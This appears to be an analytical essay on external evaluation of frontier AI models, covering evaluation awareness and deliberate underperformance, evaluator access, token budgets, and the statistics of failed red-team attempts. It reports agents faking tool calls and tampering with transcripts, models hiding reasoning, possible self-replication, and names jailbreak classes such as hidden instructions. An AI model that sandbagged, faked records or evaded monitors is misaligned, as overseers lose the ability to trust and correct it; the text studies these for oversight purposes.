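Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5 shows how much one level of access can change how a result is read. A reader who had only the scores, all 99.6% or higher, would conclude that GPT-5.5 does not underperform on purpose, even when it has a motive.

The reasoning text supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-5.5 did not underperform in a situation it often took for a test. The text showed signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the relevant samples and in none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects such a test has a reason to do its best, because the evaluators are looking for deliberate failure. The contrast with the comparison samples also suggests that something in the scenario, rather than a general habit of suspicion, made the model suspect a test, so a less conspicuous scenario might work better.

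It would be a mistake to discard the result, because nearly half of the samples had no such signs. Suppose that a model underperforms at a rate $u$ when it suspects nothing and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of the samples, the evaluator will observe underperformance at a rate of

$$o=(1-a)\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{o}{1-a}.$$

If the 52% applies to the version that scored 99.6%, and the missing 0.4% was all deliberate (although ordinary mistakes could explain it), then $u$ is about 0.8%, which is still very low. But the true value of $a$ may be higher than the text shows. If the model suspected a test in 90% of the samples, $u$ could be 4%. At 99%, $u$ could be 40%, and the same score would be nearly worthless as evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

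It is hard to know how often models suspect they are being tested without writing it down. METR reported in its summary of work from mid-2025 that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A model probably needs that sort of reasoning to plan a convincing failure on a difficult task, but it may not need it to recognise a test, which it could do without writing anything. The chain of thought is therefore better evidence against an elaborate plan to underperform than against awareness of being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo had earlier raised the same concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

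An evaluator with access to GPT-5.5's internals could train a probe for test recognition and apply it to the samples in which the model did not write that it suspected a test. This would give a second estimate of $a$. The evaluator could also suppress the pattern the probe detects and run the test again. A drop in the scores would suggest that suspicion had raised them, provided that the same intervention did not change the scores on the comparison tasks. Without that check, the drop might only mean that the intervention had damaged the model.

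External evaluators' access to raw chains of thought is no longer rare. All four companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provided it.

### Conclusions that depend on the developer's word

An outside evaluator who reads a model's chain of thought can't tell from the text alone whether the company trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. The evaluator has to ask the company, because only the company knows how it trained the model.

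When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist, a set of questions about the model and its testing. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the abilities it had measured, and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning, were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues mention one such assurance, OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

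Some of METR's findings did not depend on OpenAI's answers. An AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, and if a model writes out how it is cheating, it has cheated regardless of what the company says. The reassuring conclusions depended more on the answers. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, partly because it found no sign of this in the model's reasoning, but that is weak evidence unless the reasoning is informative. METR's measurements are also a fair guide to the model's abilities only if OpenAI had not obtained much higher scores in-house. A false answer from OpenAI would have undermined both conclusions without changing anything METR saw.

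A company's answer still has some value, because its own staff or a later evaluator can contradict a specific written statement. But readers of the GPT-5 report couldn't examine the exact statements. METR's Lucas Sato wrote in a LessWrong comment that the redactions included the checklist's specific language and further details about it. Sato added that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the report as a "robust formal oversight artifact". In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a yes-or-no attestation is the minimal grade of disclosure about internal tests. The comprehensive grade would include the full internal reports and transcripts, which would let an evaluator check the company's answer instead of just recording it.

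An evaluator can also work from documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR published it on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team, but the reviewers had started under older terms and did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. A reader who knew of the announcement and saw only the review's date could easily assume the reviewers had far more access than they did.

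A reviewer can judge an argument from a document alone. The misalignment section makes eight main claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably stop some other kinds from causing a catastrophe. A careful reader can check whether the claims follow from the evidence given and whether together they support low risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition and also drew on some non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic's own search that summer found that the monitoring had missed a batch of transcripts, and a reviewer with only a document can't discover a gap like that unless the company has noticed it and written it down.

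The same August report provides a direct comparison. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

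One difference between the public and private versions concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Both versions are compatible with a true figure of 1.97, but a reader of the public one could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR needed the private document for this calculation, but not laptops or an office, so some of the benefit people expect from embedding evaluators may be available by sharing documents with them.

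### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see.

The terms for METR followed in October. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. The company is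 also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, announced on 16 November, give each access for a defined project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms, and Transluce published the terms of its own agreement.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | A limit |
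|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams, and conversations with staff | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | Pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI joins the discussion |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
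| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts | OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These arrangements improve on testing a finished model. METR sets its own priorities within the training run, so it can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce can examine whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations measure what they should, which is hard to judge from the scores in a system card.

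How a company selects the evaluations it shares affects what an evaluator can conclude from them. Suppose a company has 20 internal evaluations, one of which has a serious flaw, and shares ten. If it picks the ten at random, the evaluator has a 50% chance of receiving the flawed one. If it chooses them by its own judgment, outsiders cannot calculate the chance, even if the company acts in good faith, because it may well share the evaluations it has examined most carefully. Selection is a particular problem for Apollo, which wants to assess whether models have ever attempted subversion during internal use. A sample of the records could reveal an attempt, but it would take a thorough search to support the claim that there were none.

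At OpenAI, Apollo must meet an extra condition before publishing information from conversations with staff. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. The rule is partly reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But an employee's warning may never reach the public if Apollo can't confirm it, although Apollo could still use it to decide where to look. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

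Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, vowed in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Whether OpenAI has done so is in dispute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the groups really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers conversations with employees important because they "help you find your blind spots."

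OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a separate set of pledges by AI companies, but that they do not fulfill Altman's promise.

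The critics are right about the current agreements. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" access, and Apollo Research calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, under rules that limit the scope of its access. The pilot therefore falls short of the standard Apollo Research set weeks earlier. OpenAI could still meet the pledge later. It and Transluce have agreed that they intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

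An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on the company, a weakness that the evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions addresses with rules on ownership and other business. Some of the new arrangements are hard cases under these rules. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the project's main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its training, not to inform the public. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may profit from the success of products like those it evaluates.

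In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to the arrangement at Anthropic because METR's staff have close social ties to the company, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic published the terms a month later, and its promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint, but not the point about authority. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank can't make those examiners leave.

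### Access, evidence and security

Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but it is easily mistaken for evidence itself. Six people who have just received company laptops have not yet found anything out. In comments on the METR arrangement, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief Irene Solaiman said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

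The results so far partly support this objection. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had high access and still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Seeing everything a company sees may simply leave an evaluator as uncertain as the company. Learning about that uncertainty is still useful to the public if the company had sounded more certain, as Anthropic arguably had about the factor of two.

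Repeatability is a bigger problem for embedded work. Anyone can rerun a published set of prompts on a public model and look for mistakes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points they could otherwise have checked. With deeper access, readers therefore rely somewhat less on the company and more on the evaluator. This is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent, so the letter's conditions matter more as access deepens. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model version so that others can replicate a test, but this would not help anyone repeat a review of past conversations and internal records.

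Companies also have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety filters learns how to get around them, and attackers would benefit if that knowledge leaked. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. This concern is now practical, because METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other developers.

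Accidents may be a more immediate danger than spies. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations that one evaluation partner had built. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access although they had been told they had none. Giving a model enough access to make a capability test informative also makes mistakes in the test more harmful.

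Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks, and they list methods from other industries. Evaluators can run many grey-box and white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies can use accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements, separate rooms for sensitive documents, and a staff member to coordinate the visit. These methods are familiar and fairly cheap, but they take staff time that a company may not have just before a release. More advanced tools for analysing secret data without exposing it can't yet be used reliably at scale.

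The principle of least privilege, one of the recommended safeguards, conflicts with the purpose of embedding. It limits evaluators to seeing only what their task requires. This works when everyone knows in advance what the task requires, as with a fixed set of biology questions, but it works badly for finding problems that nobody has thought of, because the person who decides what is relevant has the same blind spots as the rest of the company. The fourth Anthropic incident was in transcripts that the company's own search had passed over.

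A company will sometimes have good reasons to refuse an evaluator's request for access and sometimes poor ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. Transluce has negotiated a partial remedy at OpenAI. It will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Readers could tell from the published list which questions Transluce investigated without finding anything and which it had no chance to investigate, but not what was in the records it did not see.

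## How much time and computing the evaluator gets

Even an evaluator with excellent access has limited time to use it, and the model under test can use only a limited number of tokens on each task. Both limits bias the results toward understating the model's abilities and weaknesses, because a test that stops early can miss some of them.

### Why a score is a lower bound

An agent that solves a task after using 3 million tokens would normally also have solved it under a limit of 100 million, so the share of tasks it solves stays level or rises as the token limit per task grows. A score at one limit is therefore a minimum for any larger limit. If the score stopped rising long before the limit, it is probably close to the best the model can do with that harness, but if it was still rising at the limit, the test doesn't show how high it could go.

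Until late 2025 this rarely mattered in practice. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, most agents lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mainly meant a larger bill. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate:

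$$S(B)\approx a+b\log_2 B.$$

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, each adding an average of 5.4 percentage points. If that rate held, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. The gains must eventually level off, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, but a test that stops while the success rate is still rising can't show where.

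A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 cyber tasks and found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. Success took roughly thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14.

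More computing does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model that UK AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. According to UK AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But extra computing can also help outside hacking and programming. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, allowed agents 15, 30 or 50 messages, and most models became much more accurate as the limit rose. Claude models gained most, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. Evaluators therefore have to check for a plateau for each model in each subject.

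An evaluator who needs an upper bound has to use evidence other than the score, as METR did when it extrapolated the trend in time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### The cyber-range result

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges. OpenAI notes in its playbook that performance improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. The 59% figure is the largest gain, and other models gained less.

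UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main range, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The score is the average number of steps a model completes, so a 59% gain would take a model from, say, 10 steps to about 16. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts.

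Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and the two oldest models had no runs above 10 million. The upper part of some curves is therefore noisy, and the continued rise is more convincing for the models with ten full runs. UK AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens.

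Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model that UK AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have accurately reported that no model took over the network, and readers might well have concluded that the models were incapable of it, when the budget was the reason.

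### What a run of failures rules out

A null result still leaves a range of possible success rates, and the size of the test determines how wide that range is. Let $p$ now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

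If the true rate were above the limit, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

Testers of the fictional Heron 2 model made 300 attempts without success, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 100 successes. The approximation $3/n$ overstates the limit when a test has very few attempts, so the table uses the exact formula.

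| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Long agentic tests are mostly near the top of this table. A model that fails a cyber range ten times out of ten may still be able to complete it about a quarter of the time. UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. UK AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network. A few weeks later, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model from its training) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

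The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead of three. But chance could explain some of the change. A model with a steady 20% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and would succeed in at least three of ten about 32% of the time.

### From attempts to hours

People who look for weaknesses in safeguards often work continuously, without clearly separate attempts, so hours can be a more natural unit than attempts. Suppose testers discover working attacks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find nothing in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of $\lambda\approx 3/t$.

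An attacker who works at the same rate for $T$ hours succeeds with probability $1-e^{-\lambda T}$. To keep this below 10%, $\lambda T$ must be below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. Putting in the upper limit for $\lambda$ gives

$$t>\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln 0.9}\,T\approx 28\,T.$$

To say with 95% confidence that an attacker with $T$ hours has less than a 10% chance of success, the testers must therefore search for about $28T$ hours and find nothing. For an attacker with a 40-hour week, that is more than 1,100 hours. Raising the threshold to 50% would reduce the search to about $4.3T$ hours, while lowering it to 1% would increase the search to almost $300T$ hours.

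The same formula shows how little a short test rules out. If two testers search for a week, 80 hours in total, and find nothing, they can claim that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of success only if the attacker has less than three hours. An attacker with a full 40-hour week could still have up to a 78% chance, and one with the same 80 hours as the testers could have up to a 95% chance.

All this concerns a single attacker. If 20 people try independently and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

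### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that attempts are independent, that testers and attackers are equally skilled, and that the system stays the same. The calculation in hours also assumes a constant rate of discovery.

Attempts are not independent when they share an idea. Suppose the 300 attempts on Heron 2 were 30 rewordings of each of ten basic tricks, and all rewordings of a trick succeeded or failed together. The test would then provide only as much evidence as ten independent attempts, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%. Real rewordings are not perfectly correlated, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between, but a reader can't tell where from the number of attempts alone.

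In The Last Ones, the discovery rate is far from constant. Three hundred runs of 1 million tokens each would all have failed, and the $3/n$ rule would have put the success rate at no more than 1%. That limit would have been correct for runs of 1 million tokens but far too low for an attacker who lets a single run continue to 100 million, even though the short runs would have used three times as many tokens in total. Human testing has the same problem. If an attack takes two days to work out, 280 four-hour sessions are a poor substitute for 28 people who each spend a week.

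A team may instead use up its best ideas in the first fortnight and learn little in the following months, so $28T$ hours from one team can be much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The evaluator could give 29 independent teams $T$ hours each. If the attacker's chance of success were 10% or more, the probability that all 29 teams failed would be less than 5%, however the rate of discovery rose or fell within those hours. Failure by all 29 would therefore support the same claim without assuming a constant rate, though few evaluators could afford this many teams unless $T$ were small.

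If the attacker finds weaknesses twice as fast as the testers, the testers need $57T$ hours. The ratio of their speeds is usually unknown, which is a good reason to state who the testers were.

The system also changes, as it did between the two Cooling Tower tests. If a company adds safeguards, an old null result is too pessimistic. The attacker's budget can change as well. UK AISI points out that as token prices fall, more people can afford to draw out abilities that were once prohibitively expensive, even if the developer never changes the model.

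### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example of what extra time adds. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
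| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data were |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285, with roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity | The main types of message, and how agents reasoned about ethics |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the activity | The sequence of events, the large joint projects, and tampering with transcripts |

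People read only a small part of this material. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 2 million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person roughly 65 years to read full-time. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol searched the full set twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, and the investigators read selected passages, usually ones the copies had picked out. METR estimated that the job would have been infeasible in the time without the copies. However, the copies made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow.

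GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

The evidence is strongest where it shows that something happened. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files as direct evidence, so there is little doubt that agents coordinated on a large scale. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a tool call, making the record show a command or output that differed from what had actually happened. The true number would be higher if data were missing or cases were missed, and lower only if the AI classifier raised false alarms.

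The investigators also tested how complete their data were. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. It found a definite or likely author for 99. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper limit on the missing share is about 4.7%, so the sample supports a claim that the transcripts cover the agents behind more than 95% of the messages. METR wrote "well over 95%", which fits the best estimate of 99% but is somewhat stronger than the sample alone supports. Coverage of the agents' activity was lower because a transcript can break off early.

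The findings that a behaviour was absent are weaker. On the first visit, some scans covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 30 random transcripts contain no example of a behaviour, up to 9.5% of all transcripts could still contain it, or more than 120 out of 1,300. The later searches covered every transcript, which removed this sampling error, but the AI classifier could still miss examples. The first search for deception missed the faked tool calls. The investigators found them in follow-up work and added a dedicated search, which still missed at least one case they knew about.

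METR reported that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Twelve searches and a good deal of follow-up would probably have found such reasoning if it were common, so the report is fairly good evidence that it was not. But the report is poor evidence that no agent planned a serious deception, because, as METR notes, its scans could have missed much clearer examples if there were only a few.

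Some limits came from a lack of time. The team ran searches on joint projects and on how agents organised their teams, but didn't have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis. More time would not have helped with questions outside the agreed scope, such as how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team also could not run new tests on the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

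OpenAI deserves some credit for the improvement. METR had been willing to publish after the first visit with the gaps clearly described, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. The quality of the final report therefore also depended on the company's willingness to invite the team back.

### How long evaluators get

Most evaluators of new models get between a few days and three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that evaluators and developers had stated. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, though most include a quotation from the original document.

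| Model and date | Evaluator | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
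| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The entries in the table do not all measure the same thing, because having access to a model for a week is different from spending a week testing it. For GPT-5, METR received access four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini show that the parties to a test can also count its length differently. Many reports give no duration, so the table may not be typical, and it would be a mistake to read a trend into it.

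The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and a standard called AEF-1 says substantially novel systems often need that long. None of the evaluations in the table clearly reached 20 business days of work.

Companies report slightly longer access, because their answers cover the longest period they gave any evaluator. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, OpenAI reported a longest period of continuous access before release of two to three weeks, Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders can't check what those evaluators did with the time.

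Projects on a company's internal use of AI tend to run longer. The assessment window for METR's Frontier Risk Report ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 (21 weekdays), but it covered four companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks of that work inside Anthropic, trying to work out how a malicious Claude could start running unauthorised copies of itself. METR's later assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

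The search-time formula shows roughly what evaluators can claim after testing for these periods. If five testers attack a model's safeguards for three eight-hour days and find nothing, their 120 hours let them make the 10% claim about an attacker with about four hours. With 20 business days, they could make it about an attacker with 28 hours. Even under the European standard, then, a small team could conclude little from failed attempts alone about an attacker who spends a full working week. They could conclude more with other evidence, such as an understanding of why the attacks failed.

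Sometimes an evaluator has too little time to make a formal assessment. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Its early access therefore doesn't show that it found nothing wrong.

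### The case for short tests

Short tests can produce results before a release decision, when the company can still act on them. An evaluator can also repeat them on every new checkpoint, which keeps the results current. METR's two-week test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max produced preliminary findings ten days after the first checkpoint arrived, and these might have been more useful than a perfect report three months later.

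At least for cyber tasks, the cost of tokens constrains evaluators less than the need for skilled people's time and for enough long runs to get a precise estimate. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's average run cost around $10 and its most expensive less than $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with five runs each would cost about $5,000. Even on Zero Energy, a much harder range, UK AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

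Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each costs $200 per success, which many attackers could afford despite the 5% success rate. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what a cost-conscious attacker would spend. It is less suitable for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, because a government or a determined criminal group may not care about efficiency.

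Evaluators also have to trade repetition against depth. With 100 million tokens, an evaluator can do 40 runs of 2.5 million or a single run of 100 million. If all 40 short runs fail, the upper limit on the success rate at 2.5 million tokens is about 7%. If the single long run fails, the upper limit is 95%, which is almost no information, but only the long run could have completed The Last Ones.

The strongest reason to keep a small fixed budget is that it lets evaluators compare results over time. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for cyber tasks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

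Giving every model the same small token budget can still understate how quickly models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, UK AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter.

An evaluator can do both. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator with only a week could do something similar on a small scale by running the full set of tasks with a small token budget, then rerunning a few of the hardest with ten times as many tokens. If the model solves nothing new, the scores from the first run are probably close to its limit with that harness. If it solves more tasks,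 the report should give those scores as lower bounds.

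## Which attacks and test conditions are chosen

Extra time and tokens help only with the attacks that testers think of trying. Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards are grouped by general approach into attack classes. Five broad classes are disguising a request, spreading it over a long conversation, searching automatically for prompts that work, hiding instructions in material the model reads, and misusing an account that the company trusts. Some systems are open to other classes of attack, such as fine-tuning a model whose weights anyone can download. No list is complete, because people keep inventing new classes. An evaluator with a week or two has to choose even among the known ones.

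### Why untested classes matter

An attacker who finds an approach that works can use it every time. If $r_i$ is the chance that an attempt in class $i$ succeeds, the system's weakness against an attacker who knows all $k$ classes is

$$W=\max(r_1,r_2,\dots,r_k).$$

The average success rate across attack classes can be much lower than the rate for the most effective class. If four classes never succeed and a fifth succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 16%, but an attacker who knows about the fifth class will succeed 80% of the time.

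Suppose the testers of the fictional Heron 2 had split their 300 attempts evenly among three of the five classes, and every attempt had failed.

| Attack class | Attempts | Successes | True success rate compatible with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 100 | 0 | 0 to 3% |
| Long conversations | 100 | 0 | 0 to 3% |
| Automated search | 100 | 0 | 0 to 3% |
| Hidden instructions | None | Not tested | 0 to 100% |
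| Trusted accounts | None | Not tested | 0 to 100% |

The 3% limits come from applying the $3/n$ rule to each class separately. The test puts no upper limit on $W$, because the testers would have seen the same 300 failures whether attacks in the two untested classes always worked or never did. "None of 300 attempts succeeded" could be true of a system that can be attacked successfully every time with a stolen account.

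If testers had made 60 attempts in each of the five classes and all had failed, the upper limit would have been about 5% for every class, and therefore for $W$ when considering only those five classes. For a claim about the whole system, that is far better than a limit of 3% for three classes and no limit for the others. But testing more classes leaves the testers less time for each one.

Real attackers may not know which class works best, but this gives the system only limited protection. In the 80% example, an attacker who tries each class once has an 80% chance of success after five attempts, and one who tries each class twice has a 96% chance after ten. Once somebody publishes the method, other attackers can use it without having to search.

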